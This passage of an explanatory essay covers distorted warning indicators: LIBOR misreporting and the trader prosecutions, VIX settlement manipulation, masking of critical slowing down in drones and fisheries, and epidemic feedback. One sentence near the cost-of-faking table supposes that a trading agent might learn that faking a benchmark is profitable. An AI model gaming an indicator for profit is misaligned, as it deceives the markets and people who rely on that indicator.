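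On 29 November 2007, a Barclays submitter planned to submit 5.50% for one-month dollar loans, although the bank was seeing offers of 5.60%. His managers feared bad publicity because the next highest bank was at 5.30%, so Barclays submitted 5.30% too. On these figures the change did not affect LIBOR, because the calculation would have discarded Barclays' rate either way, but it removed a sign of trouble at one bank. Such changes distorted the average more on days when they brought Barclays' rate in among those of the other banks. On 17 March 2008, just after the investment bank Bear Stearns agreed to a rescue takeover, managers told submitters to match the market. Barclays' one-year rate dropped by 0.46 percentage points, from the highest on the panel to below those of seven other banks.

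Earlier that month, the FSA had asked Barclays what it was paying to borrow for one year. The submitter intended to say LIBOR plus 0.20 points. After speaking to a manager, he told the FSA that Barclays was paying LIBOR exactly.

### How far LIBOR understated the stress

Outsiders became suspicious in the spring of 2008. Three-month dollar LIBOR rose by 0.17 percentage points in the two days around a *Wall Street Journal* article of 16 April, its largest two-day rise since the previous August, according to the New York Fed's *Recent Concerns Regarding LIBOR's credibility* (2008). Banks may have raised their submissions because people were checking them, although the article could also have made lenders more nervous. On 29 May the newspaper compared the banks' submissions with the cost of insuring their debt against default, and found that several were reporting lower rates than this cost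 seemed to justify. *Libor manipulation* notes that the newspaper said its analysis did not prove that the banks were lying.

Misreporting was hard to prove because banks had almost stopped lending to one another for longer than overnight, leaving few real loans to compare with the submissions. King and Lewis (2020), in *Credit Risk, Liquidity, and Lies*, therefore modelled the banks' incentives to misreport. They matched each bank's submissions from 2007 to 2013 with the cost of insuring its debt for the same length of time as the loan. They estimate that misreporting lowered LIBOR by as much as 0.35 percentage points at the height of the crisis.

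An error of that size would have hidden only about a tenth of the gap between three-month LIBOR and a nearly risk-free rate in October 2008, when the gap exceeded 3.5 percentage points. Anyone watching LIBOR would still have seen the crisis. In late 2007 the gap was mostly below one point, and a much smaller error could have made a difference.

Misreporting also hid the cause of the stress. When King and Lewis assumed that all submissions were honest, fear of default seemed to play little or no part in banks' borrowing costs. When they allowed for misreporting, fear of default explained most of the jump in those costs around the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The cause matters to a central bank because emergency loans can relieve a shortage of cash but cannot make an insolvent bank solvent. The estimate depends on their model of why banks lie and on prices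 for default insurance that were sometimes only dealers' quotes.

### The traders' convictions

Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people for trying to influence LIBOR or its euro equivalent, EURIBOR, to profit from trades. Juries convicted seven of them, two pleaded guilty and 11 were acquitted. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, was sentenced to 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11.

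In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Hayes and Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a submission could not be honest if the bank had considered its commercial interests at all. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong. It said that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, that several answers could be reasonable on the same day, and that the jury should have decided whether the submitters believed the rates they gave. The court added that a properly instructed jury would have had "ample evidence" to convict either man.

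Updates to the Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) report that the Court of Appeal overturned six more convictions in October 2026, including that of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty, leaving one of the original nine convictions in place. These rulings don't affect the evidence that LIBOR was too low during the crisis, which comes mostly from regulators' findings and statistics, but they show how hard it is to police an indicator made of opinions. Since 2012, British law has made it a crime to knowingly give a false or misleading statement for setting a benchmark, but a prosecutor still has to prove what the submitter believed.

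### How option prices become the VIX

The VIX, an index published by the Chicago exchange Cboe, estimates how much American shares will swing over the next month. Journalists often call it the fear index. Cboe calculates it from options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its owner if the S&P 500 ends below a certain level, called the strike, and a call option pays if it ends above. Both cost more when traders expect large swings. Apart from small corrections, the formula is

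(VIX/100)² = (2/T) × sum of (gap between strikes / strike² × option price)

where T is the time covered, about 1/12 of a year. A VIX of 20 means an expected standard deviation of 20% a year, or about 5.8% over a month.

Dividing by the square of the strike gives extra weight to puts that pay only after a large fall. If strikes are evenly spaced, a put with a strike 20% below the market counts 1.56 times as much as one at the market level (1/0.8²). The listed strikes are usually further apart far from the market, which gives those options still more weight. Few people trade them, so a small order can change their prices. The calculation leaves out options that have no bid, so a bid of a few cents can also bring an option into it.

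Traders can't buy the VIX itself, but they can buy futures that pay according to its value on a set date. Cboe calculates that value from the prices of S&P 500 options in a special auction, where traders submit orders (Bloomberg View, 2017). Each future pays $1,000 per point, so someone who holds 10,000 of them gains $10 million if the auction raises the VIX by one point. Raising it by overpaying for some thinly traded puts might cost much less.

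Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, looked for signs of manipulation in trading volumes. Volume spiked at settlement, but only in the options used to calculate the settlement value, and most in those with the greatest influence on it. Options whose inclusion could make the index jump also attracted extra trading.

Cboe's leaders defended the index in an open letter in April 2018, reported by CAIA (2018). The innocent explanation is hedging. A firm that has balanced its VIX futures with S&P 500 options loses one side of that position when the futures expire, and it may replace them by trading the same options in the same proportions as the formula uses. Griffin and Shams tested this by comparing puts with calls, the number of contracts open around settlement, and a similar European index that settles by a different procedure. They concluded that neither hedging nor traders'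 preference for trading when the market is busy fitted the data.

This is good evidence that something unusual happens at settlement, but we can't tell from volumes who traded or why. The European comparison is also open to doubt, because contracts on that index settle on a half-hour average, so honest hedgers would have less reason to trade all at once. In December 2017 the VIX settled at 8.75, 13% below its close of 10.03 the evening before. BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports that the drop caught traders' attention. But the index had already fallen to 9.6 by nine that morning as share futures rose, so manipulation could explain at most part of the drop.

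### Funds that had to buy on 5 February 2018

Some investment products can amplify a rise in the VIX without anyone trying to deceive. By the end of 2017, after a long calm, investors had about $4 billion in funds that either multiplied the daily change in VIX futures or moved in the opposite direction. The Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) explains why both kinds had to buy futures after a rise.

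Suppose a doubling fund has $200 million of assets and therefore holds $400 million of futures. If futures rise by 10%, it gains $40 million. Its assets are now $240 million, so it needs $480 million of futures. It holds only $440 million, so it buys another $40 million. An inverse fund with the same assets has sold $200 million of futures short. The rise costs it $20 million, which leaves assets of $180 million, but its short position has grown to $220 million. It too must buy $40 million. In general,

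purchase = L × (L − 1) × assets × rise in futures

where L is 2 for the doubling fund and −1 for the inverse fund. The result is positive in both cases.

Other traders knew that these funds made their adjustments just before 4:15 p.m. On 5 February 2018, as share prices fell and the VIX rose, some traders began bidding up futures from about 3:30 p.m. in anticipation of the funds' purchases. The higher prices forced the funds to buy even more. At 4:08 p.m., 115,862 contracts changed hands in one minute, around a quarter of the market. The VIX ended the day 20 points higher, its largest daily increase since the crash of 1987, and one inverse fund lost 84% of its value and closed.

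Model estimates cited by BIS suggest that expectations of future volatility rose much less than the index did. But the demand for VIX futures also helped to produce some of the real turbulence that the index is meant to measure. Dealers who sold futures to the funds protected themselves by selling share futures, which pushed share prices down further.

### Quotes without trades on 5 August 2024

On 5 August 2024, after Japanese shares had fallen by 12%, the VIX reached almost 66 before the American stock market opened. It had passed that level only in the crises of 2008 and 2020. By the close it had fallen to about 39.

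*Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024) traces much of the spike to the way dealers quote option prices. Between settlements, Cboe calculates the VIX from the midpoint between the highest price a buyer bids and the lowest price a seller asks for each option, whether or not anyone trades. Suppose a put has a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15, so the midpoint is 10. If both rise by 5 cents, the midpoint becomes 15. But if dealers fear that everyone wants to buy and nobody wants to sell, they may raise the bid to 10 and the ask to 30. The midpoint then doubles to 20, although no option has changed hands.

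That morning, the bid-ask spread for some puts with strikes far below the market level exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% on other days. Puts with strikes below the market level accounted for roughly 86% of the spike. Dealers had already sold large numbers of puts in the preceding days and were reluctant to sell more, which gave them a reason to quote wide spreads even if they had no wish to move the VIX.

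BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024) reports that August VIX futures rose by only about 5 points while the index rose by 42. This only partly supports Todorov and Vilkov, because the futures had two weeks left to run and their buyers were betting on how frightened the market would be later in the month. Cboe maintained that a spike was unsurprising in a panic, and a close of 39 does indicate real alarm. But a risk manager who had cut positions automatically at 8:37 that morning would have acted on a number that fell 27 points the same day.

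### Benchmarks built on real trades

Duffie and Stein mainly recommend calculating benchmarks from actual transactions wherever possible, because it costs money to make a false trade but not to give a false opinion. But traders can manipulate transactions too. Zhang (2019) studies this problem in contracts that depend on traded prices. Such contracts exist for oil, gold, cattle and many other goods.

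A simple calculation shows when it pays. Suppose a trader's contracts gain C dollars for each point on the benchmark, and raising the market price by one point takes purchases of d units. To raise it by m points, the trader buys d × m units at an average of m/2 above their true value, so

profit = C × m − d × m²/2

The trader's profit is largest when m = C/d. If C is $1 million and d is 4 million units, the most profitable distortion is a quarter of a point. The trader gains $250,000 on the contracts and loses $125,000 on the purchases. Doubling the market's depth halves the most profitable distortion, but doubling the size of the contracts as well restores it. This is why Duffie and Stein considered the market for loans between banks too small to support contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, however carefully anyone calculated the rate.

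Averaging a benchmark over a longer period makes it more expensive to manipulate. If it is an average over ten periods with equally deep markets, a trader has to distort all ten to move it by the same amount, which costs ten times as much. Duffie and Stein also favour giving small trades less weight and including more kinds of borrowing, such as short-term debt that banks sell to investment funds. They warn that a broader benchmark may measure the original quantity less exactly. Averaging also delays a warning, which matters because a bank run can be over within days, as Silicon Valley Bank's was in two. If banks' borrowing costs jump by 0.50 percentage points overnight, a five-day average rises by only 0.10 points on the first day.

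Another reform removed part of the motive for lying. From mid-2013, the public no longer saw each bank's LIBOR submission on the day it was made. A bank with a high borrowing cost could report it without attracting press coverage, but investors lost a timely sign of which banks were in trouble.

Regulators eventually phased out LIBOR. Its main American replacement, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), is based on overnight loans backed by government bonds, a market of well over a trillion dollars a day. SOFR is much harder to manipulate, but because the lenders hold safe collateral, it provides very little information about whether banks are sound. The reform fixed the benchmark for contracts but lost the warning indicator. A stress gauge based on unsecured loans would be difficult to restore because such loans become scarce in a crisis. Money and Banking's *Alternative Reference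 Rates* lists daily publication, even in adverse conditions, among the requirements for LIBOR's replacements. A rate based on longer-term loans between banks could not have met that requirement in 2008.

### What it costs to fake an indicator

The cost depends mostly on what goes into the number.

| Source of the reading | Example | What someone must do to distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | LIBOR submissions | State a different number |
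| Quotes | The VIX before the market opens | Offer prices that somebody might accept |
| Trades in a thin market | The VIX at settlement | Lose money on a few trades |
| Trades in a deep market | SOFR | Lose money on a very large volume of trades |
| Completed payments | Deposits leaving a bank | Move the money |

An indicator that is expensive to fake is still worth faking if enough money depends on it. The manipulator could be a person or a trading agent that has learned that faking it is profitable. A large depositor could also distort the payments record by withdrawing money just to move the indicator, but the bank would really have lost the deposit, so the warning would be partly true.

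Supervisors can make faking harder by comparing indicators that depend on different people. In 2008, a bank could lower its LIBOR submission for free. But the *Wall Street Journal* compared submissions with the price of insurance on each bank's debt. To pass that comparison, a bank would also have had to push down the insurance price, in a market where other traders could bet that it would fail.

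## Does active control hide the approach of a tipping point?

A manager can spoil a warning indicator without meaning to deceive anyone, by keeping the system steady. When a central bank defends a currency peg, it trades until the exchange rate stops moving, so the rate gives no warning before the peg breaks. Autopilots and fishery managers also correct small deviations, and so do honey bees, which warm or cool their hive to protect the brood. Critical slowing down is a change in how a system recovers from small deviations, so good control could hide it without removing the danger of a tipping point.

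### A controller in the one-variable model

Take the lake model, in which a deviation x shrinks at the system's own recovery rate λ, and add a controller that pushes back with strength k:

dx = −(λ + k)x dt + σ dW

The system now recovers at rate λ + k, so the earlier formulas for autocorrelation and variance hold with λ + k in place of λ. The controller's correction at any moment is −kx. The variance of this correction, k² times the variance of x, is a simple measure of control effort, meaning the size and variation of the corrections. The table assumes σ = 1 and one measurement every half unit of time.

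| Controller | λ | k | Autocorrelation of the state | Variance of the state | Variance of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 |
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.95 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Fixed | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Adaptive | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive | −1 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.67 |

A fixed controller weakens the signal. As λ falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises by 0.34 without control but by only 0.13 with it. An estimate based on 50 measurements is typically off by about 0.14 at these values, so an analyst could easily miss the rise.

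An adaptive controller corrects more strongly as the system weakens. If λ + k stays at 3, the autocorrelation and variance of the state don't change, but the variance of the corrections more than doubles, from 0.67 to 1.40, so the warning sign appears in the corrections instead of the state. In the last row λ is negative, so deviations would grow if the controller stopped, as a broom balanced on a palm falls when the hand stops moving. The system has passed the tipping point it would have without control, but its state is as steady as before.

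### Limits and delays

Real controllers can apply only a limited force. Suppose the limit is 2. With λ at −1, a deviation of x pulls outwards with a force of x, so the controller can reverse only deviations smaller than 2. It reaches its limit when the deviation reaches 0.5 (4 × 0.5 = 2), which in this example happens about a fifth of the time. At a deviation of 1, the net pull back is 1, compared with 3 for a controller without a limit. Recovery from larger shocks slows and the state finally shows warning signs, but by then one big shock could cause the collapse. If λ falls further, to −2, the controller can reverse only deviations smaller than 1.

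Controllers also respond late, to where the system was a moment ago, so a strong correction may arrive after the system has already come back and push it out on the other side. In the model, the longest delay at which the system stays stable is 1.21 time units when λ is 1 and k is 2. It drops to 0.55 when λ is 0.1 and k is 2.9, and to 0.34 in the last row of the table. The adaptive controller therefore keeps the state steady but makes the system increasingly sensitive to delay.

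A delay in the controller's response can also bring back the slowing that control would otherwise remove. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues simulated a weight on a spring, held in place by a controller with a sluggish motor. Autocorrelation climbed towards 1 as the controller's strength rose from 0.5 to 3, and the system became unstable once the strength passed 4.59. Whether control hides an approaching collapse may therefore depend on how promptly it acts.

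### Forests, fish and bees

People act as a controller when they protect a resource more as it becomes scarcer. As *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* explains, models of this behaviour often assume that people copy whoever seems to be doing better:

rate of change of c = s × c × (1 − c) × advantage of conserving

Here c is the share of people who conserve and s is how fast people learn from one another. The advantage depends on the cost of conservation, on social norms, and on a term that grows as the resource shrinks.

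Chris Bauch and colleagues fitted a forest model of this kind to social and ecological data from old-growth forests in Oregon and found the weakened and ambiguous warning signals described earlier. People in the model become complacent when the forest seems protected and respond quickly when it is in immediate danger. The controller's k is therefore small when the forest is safe and large near the threshold, which explains why the forest can linger there.

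A very strong response can make things worse. In some forest models, people value conservation only once the forest is nearly gone, so they cut heavily until then and stop until it has regrown. Forest cover and public opinion then oscillate, much as a machine does when its controller reacts strongly and late, and the forest risks collapse at each low point.

In his working notes, *Summarizing Earlier Warning Signal Under Control Notes*, the ecologist Carl Boettiger compares managed and unmanaged populations and reports that management decreases the warning signal. The notes are brief and are weak evidence by themselves, but they agree with the formula.

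*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that this indicator was of no practical use for predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies. Masking would explain this result, because bees control the temperature of their hives. But signals can also be missing without active control. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), the usual indicators may emerge only very close to the tipping point in systems with many interacting variables, even if the mechanism of collapse is the same.

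### Flights with damaged propellers

The main evidence that a signal can survive control comes from drones. Van Beers and colleagues flew a self-steering, half-kilogram drone with four propellers. They cut 10% or 15% off the blades of one propeller at a time. With 30% missing, the drone consistently lost control and shot upwards while its rotor speeds oscillated violently. With 15% missing, this happened only occasionally, in demanding conditions.

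The researchers completed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 with intact propellers, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. The drone hovered or followed circles and boxes, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. A drone with 10% damage could follow its path almost as closely as an intact one, so the damage was hard to detect from its position. They instead measured the speed of each rotor 500 times a second, removed the slow trends, and calculated lag-1 autocorrelation over 0.6-second windows.

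Autocorrelation rose with damage. A randomly chosen rotor reading from the flights with 10% damage was higher than one from the intact flights 59% of the time, and with 15% damage this rose to 76%. If damage made no difference, it would be 50%. The typical rise was small, at 0.006 with 10% damage and 0.027 with 15%. The test could not reliably distinguish 10% damage to a front propeller from no damage. Damage at the rear had a clearer effect, probably because the battery sits there and makes the rear rotors work harder.

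These results show that the indicator responds to damage, but they are weaker evidence that it measures how close the drone is to losing control. Most of the rise came from the damaged rotor itself. A shortened blade vibrates and has to spin faster, which might change the autocorrelation of its speed even in a drone that was in no danger of losing control. Van Beers and colleagues also flew a second drone, whose software could keep it hovering with 55% damage. Its autocorrelation rose with damage too, but this comparison doesn't show whether the damage or the loss of stability caused the rise either, because the two changed together.

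### A simulated pendulum

*Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rod balanced upright on a cart. A controller moves the cart to keep the rod up, using a motor that lags slightly behind its commands. To weaken the system without breaking any part of it, the researchers multiplied the force that tips the rod over by various factors, where 1 is normal gravity. They ran 100 simulations at each level.

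| Tipping force, compared with normal | Average error in the rod's angle (radians) | Median autocorrelation of the motor's force | Runs in which the rod fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3.0 | 0.544 | Not reported, as most rods fell | 98% |

When the tipping force doubled from its normal level, the autocorrelation of the motor's force rose from 0.74 to 0.79, while the rod's angle was still as accurate as it had been at half the normal tipping force. At 2.5 times the normal tipping force, the error in the angle had more than tripled, so the angle also gave a warning, but only at the last step before failure. This is good evidence that the motor's corrections can reveal lost stability earlier than the rod's angle does, at least in a system with a slow motor and noisy sensors.

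The same simulations show why a single reading is hard to interpret. In a second experiment, the researchers made the cart lighter, which forces the controller to react faster. Both experiments included a pendulum with normal gravity and a 2-kilogram cart. Its autocorrelation was 0.74 in the first, where the cart started slightly off-centre, and 0.71 in the second, where it started in the middle. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between some rows of the table. An operator would need to compare a reading with others taken from the healthy system under the same conditions, and even then the indicator would not show how far away the threshold was.

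Real flights confirmed that autocorrelation reveals rotor damage only under some conditions. When a damaged rotor had lost about 14.5% of its thrust, autocorrelation was no higher than with a healthy rotor while the drone hovered, but it was higher when the drone flew a figure of eight. With a 21.5% loss, autocorrelation was higher even while the drone hovered. In five figure-of-eight flights with that loss, the drone crashed three times and repeatedly shot upwards in the other two.

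Another paper from the group, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026), turns the indicator into an alarm. Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues tested the alarm on four drones and 91 real losses of control, most of them provoked by a very fast spin. It gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, which is long for a machine that corrects itself hundreds of times a second. High autocorrelation alone produced too many false alarms, so the alarm also compares recent readings with those from normal flight. It can't warn of a collision or a sudden breakage, because in those cases the drone doesn't approach instability gradually.

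### Choosing what to measure

In the one-variable model, a correction is k times the deviation. With k constant, the corrections have the same autocorrelation as the state, and the only extra information is in their size. A drone is different because its motors lag and its heavy body smooths out fast oscillations. When the controller and the motors start to overreact to each other, the rotor speeds oscillate quickly, and the problem is visible there before it is visible in the flight path.

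Van Beers and colleagues describe their method as model-free, and it needs no equations for the drone. But they chose to measure the rotors because they understood how a drone flies. Lohmann, in *Observables for early-warning signals of tipping points*, argues that early warnings need such knowledge in practice, because only some of the variables in a system with many are directly involved in the tipping. An analyst who measures the wrong variable may see no warning.

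For a fishery, the equivalent of rotor speed is how hard the fleet works. Suppose boats keep landing 100 tonnes of fish a week while the stock falls by half. If the catch per day at sea is proportional to the stock, it also halves, so the boats need twice as many days at sea to land the same weekly catch. The *Global Tipping Points* report of 2023 lists catch per unit of effort and fishers' profits among the social data that can warn of a collapse. According to the report, three modelling studies, by Bauch and colleagues, Richter and Dakos, and Lade and colleagues, found that social data gave the only reliable warnings.

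That reading is too strong for at least one of them. *Regime shifts in a social-ecological system* (Lade, Tavoni and colleagues, 2013) models people who share a resource such as fish or irrigation water. Some cooperate by taking a modest amount, and the rest take more. Cooperators shun the others, for example by refusing to lend them machinery, and this works better when there are more cooperators. The share of cooperators grows when the cost of being shunned plus the cost of the extra harvesting exceeds the income from that harvesting.

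The resource in this model cannot collapse abruptly by itself, but the combined system of resource and users can. A richer supply can trigger the collapse by raising the income from taking more. Some cooperators then stop cooperating, shunning becomes less effective, and overuse ruins the resource. A manager who watched only the supply would think things were improving.

Lade and colleagues measured how consistently each indicator rose before the collapse, on a scale where 1 means each value was higher than the one before and 0 means no trend.

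| Series | Trend in standard deviation | Trend in autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Amount of the resource | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The best signal was social, but the resource also showed warning signs, and its autocorrelation rose more consistently than that of the cooperators. These results come from one simulated run, and Lade and colleagues call them preliminary because they had not measured how often such trends appear as false alarms.

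### When a falling indicator means danger

A stronger controller lowers autocorrelation and variance, which looks like a sign of stability, but both can also drop before a collapse. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, return to the ball in a well and move the sides closer together while keeping the rim at the same height. The sides become steeper, so the ball rolls back faster after a small push, but it has a shorter distance to travel to get out.

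Halving the well's width quadruples the recovery rate λ. If λ starts at 1 and measurements are taken every half unit of time as before, autocorrelation falls from 0.61 to 0.14 and variance from 0.50 to 0.13. Random shocks now push the ball out in a quarter of the time on average.

Titus and colleagues simulated a species that loses territory to a competitor and dies out if its numbers fall below a critical level. Variance and autocorrelation both dropped by more than half as the territory shrank, and all 5,000 simulated populations collapsed. If we picture the stable population as a ball resting in a well, the loss of territory narrows the well. The same fall in the indicators is a sign of safety if the well also gets deeper. If it flattens while narrowing, the two effects may cancel and leave the indicators unchanged.

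Control effort can help an analyst interpret a fall in autocorrelation. In the one-variable model, a stronger controller keeps the state steadier but makes larger corrections. If the safe range narrows while the controller stays the same, both the deviations and the corrections shrink. A fall in both autocorrelation and control effort therefore deserves a closer look, although it could also mean that the system has recovered.

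### A manager who can tip the system

In all these cases the threat comes from outside the controller or from its technical faults. A fishery manager, however, sets the catch, which may itself cause the collapse. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025), Diekert, Heyen and colleagues model a manager who does not know where the tipping point is. A scientific agency watches an indicator such as autocorrelation and warns the manager when the indicator passes a trigger value. The indicator is informative only if the manager puts the system under some stress, so getting information is risky.

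According to a summary of the result by the University of Augsburg, where Diekert works, a manager who has a warning system starts more cautiously. If no warning comes, the manager concludes that the tipping point is probably far away and takes more. As a result, the total risk of collapse can be higher than it would be without the system.

Suppose the tipping point is equally likely to be at any catch between 0 and 100. Without a warning system, the manager takes 30 and has a 30% chance of causing a collapse. With a warning system, the manager starts at 25, with a 25% risk. The system should warn if the tipping point lies between 25 and 50, but it misses 40% of these cases. If no warning comes, the manager raises the catch to 50. The missed cases add 10 percentage points (0.4 × 25%), for a total risk of 35%. Yet the average catch, counting a collapse as zero, rises from 21 to about 29, so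 a manager who cares mainly about the catch would still want the system.

Diekert and colleagues conclude that the trigger should lie between the value that reduces risk the most and the value that adds the most economic benefit. Their model assumes that the manager's actions directly determine whether the system tips, and it leaves out the possibility that management steadies the stock, which might weaken the indicator. If such control raised the share of missed warnings in the example from 40% to 80%, the total risk of collapse would be 45%.

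## Do published epidemic figures change the epidemic?

During an epidemic, people see fewer friends when reported deaths rise and go out more when they fall, so the published figures can alter the spread of the disease. Unlike a bank run, this reaction limits itself. Staying at home is a strategic substitute, meaning that each person gains less from it when others are already staying at home and infections are rare. Reports of many deaths should therefore tend to reduce later deaths.

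### Why deaths can level off

Standard epidemic models assume that people keep meeting each other at the same rate throughout an epidemic. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 2.5, cases in these models keep rising until 60% of people are immune, because at that point each case infects only one other person on average (2.5 × 0.4 = 1).

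Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let transmission respond to deaths. They divide the transmission rate by

1 + (δ/δc)^k

Here δ is the daily death rate, δc is the death rate that alarms people enough to halve transmission, and k is how sharply they react around that level. While few people are immune, deaths level off when each case infects one other:

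R₀ / (1 + (δ/δc)^k) = 1, so δ = δc × (R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

When R₀ is 2.5, deaths plateau at 1.5δc if k is 1 and at about 1.2δc if k is 2. In a population of 10 million where δc is 50 deaths a day, those plateaus are 75 and about 61 deaths a day. If k is 2, a public forecast of 61 would be a fixed point, because people who expect that many deaths take just enough care to keep deaths at that level.

Such a plateau can last a long time. If 1% of infections are fatal, 61 deaths a day correspond to 6,100 infections a day, and it would take more than two years to infect half the population. The plateau's level depends more on how many deaths people tolerate than on the virus. When k is 2, doubling δc doubles the deaths, while doubling R₀ to 5 raises them by only 63%.

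### Late figures and repeated waves

Deaths come weeks after the infections that cause them, and health agencies need more time to report them. A simplified version of the model with k = 1 shows the effect of this delay. Suppose one round of infections takes about a week, and measure each round by the daily deaths that it will eventually cause, in multiples of δc. Then

next round = 2.5 × this round / (1 + deaths that people currently see)

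| Delay before people see the deaths | Round 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One round | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Two rounds | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

With a delay of two rounds, people are still reacting to a low death toll while infections climb to three times the plateau level. They then stay cautious until infections have fallen to about a quarter of that level, and by the time they relax fully, the next wave has begun. In Weitz and colleagues' fuller model, the swings grew as the average time from hospital admission to death rose from 7 to 28 days. Faster reporting could therefore make an epidemic steadier even if people's tolerance for deaths stayed the same.

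### Fear and government orders

These models assume that people react to danger without being told to. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tested this with mobile phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Fear and stay-at-home orders arrived at about the same time, so Goolsbee and Syverson separated their effects by comparing businesses in the same commuting zone but under different rules. Illinois, for example, issued an order on 20 March, and Wisconsin followed a week later. Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, had to shut down, while neighbouring Davenport, Iowa, never had to.

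Visits to shops fell by 60%, but government orders explained only about 7 percentage points of this. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed most of the fall to the orders. Visits had started to drop before most orders took effect, they fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and customers avoided the busiest shops most. When governments lifted the orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

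This is strong evidence that most people would have stayed away from shops even without the orders. But the comparison may understate the orders' effect, because an order in Illinois could also have alarmed people across the river in Iowa. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite a study that attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies but could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did.

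People also did not react quite as the simple model predicts. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's data on people's movements in 17 American states. In most of them, people began to move around more before deaths had peaked. The researchers could reproduce this by assuming that people tire of staying at home but keep safer habits, such as wearing masks. They chose that explanation after seeing the data. A simpler possibility is that people were watching the number of new cases, which peaks before deaths do.

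None of this isolates the effect of the published number. People who never look at the statistics may still react to closed schools or a neighbour in hospital. Researchers could separate these effects by comparing places with similar outbreaks where agencies reported deaths at different speeds.

### Forecasts that leave out the reaction

Early in an outbreak, the data contain almost no information about how people will react. When deaths are at 2% of δc and k is 1, caution reduces transmission by only 2%, so cases grow almost exactly as they would if nobody reacted. But a model that assumes nobody reacts, with an R₀ of 2.5, predicts that about 89% of people will eventually catch the disease.

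Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz found in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting* that forecasts made without accounting for changes in behaviour can stay wrong even as new data come in. They simulated outbreaks in which people reduced their contacts, and updated two forecasting models after each new observation. The model that included behaviour change recovered from its early errors. The other model's forecasts stayed poor because updating it could only adjust numbers such as the infection rate, and it had no way to represent people becoming more careful.

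Data from the first American wave show a related bias. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted models with and without a behavioural response to COVID-19 deaths for 19 states and Washington, D.C. Including the response improved the fit in at least 18 of the 20 places. In their main comparison, the standard model, which omits the response, underestimated R₀, typically by 1.26, yet overestimated the share of people who would be infected, typically by 3 percentage points and by almost 8 in Wisconsin.

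These two errors have the same cause, although they seem to contradict each other. The standard model uses a single transmission rate for both the fast start and the slower spread that followed, so the fitted rate is too low for the start. In that model only immunity can end the wave, so more people have to catch the disease before it does. Pant and colleagues reproduced both errors in simulated outbreaks where they knew the true values.

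The model treats a government order issued in response to deaths the same way as private fear, so its better fit does not show that people reacted voluntarily. The researchers also excluded 31 places, mostly because they had too few deaths or no clear wave of deaths, so the bias may be larger or smaller elsewhere.

Forecasts that ignore behaviour can also be too optimistic. An early model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which influenced American policy, assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen. In many states they fell much more slowly, as we would expect from the plateau formula. By contrast, the Ebola forecasts reviewed in Harvard Pop Center's *How accurately have prediction models forecast cases and deaths during previous epidemics?* (2020) mostly overestimated cases and deaths.

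Many modellers still leave behaviour out. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 studies of COVID-19 measures, only 38% of which tried to include it. In the paper's model, people take precautions when these seem worth the trouble, which depends on how common the infection is. Hong, Das and colleagues estimated these incentives from hospital data for Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona, and forecast the following weeks more accurately than a standard seasonal model did.

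The standard model is a fairly weak benchmark, since it assumes that nobody ever reacts. In tests on simulated data, Hong and colleagues also found that a small error in the estimated incentives could make the forecast miss a peak when the incentives were close to the boundary between waves that fade and waves that grow at first.

### When a warning succeeds and looks wrong

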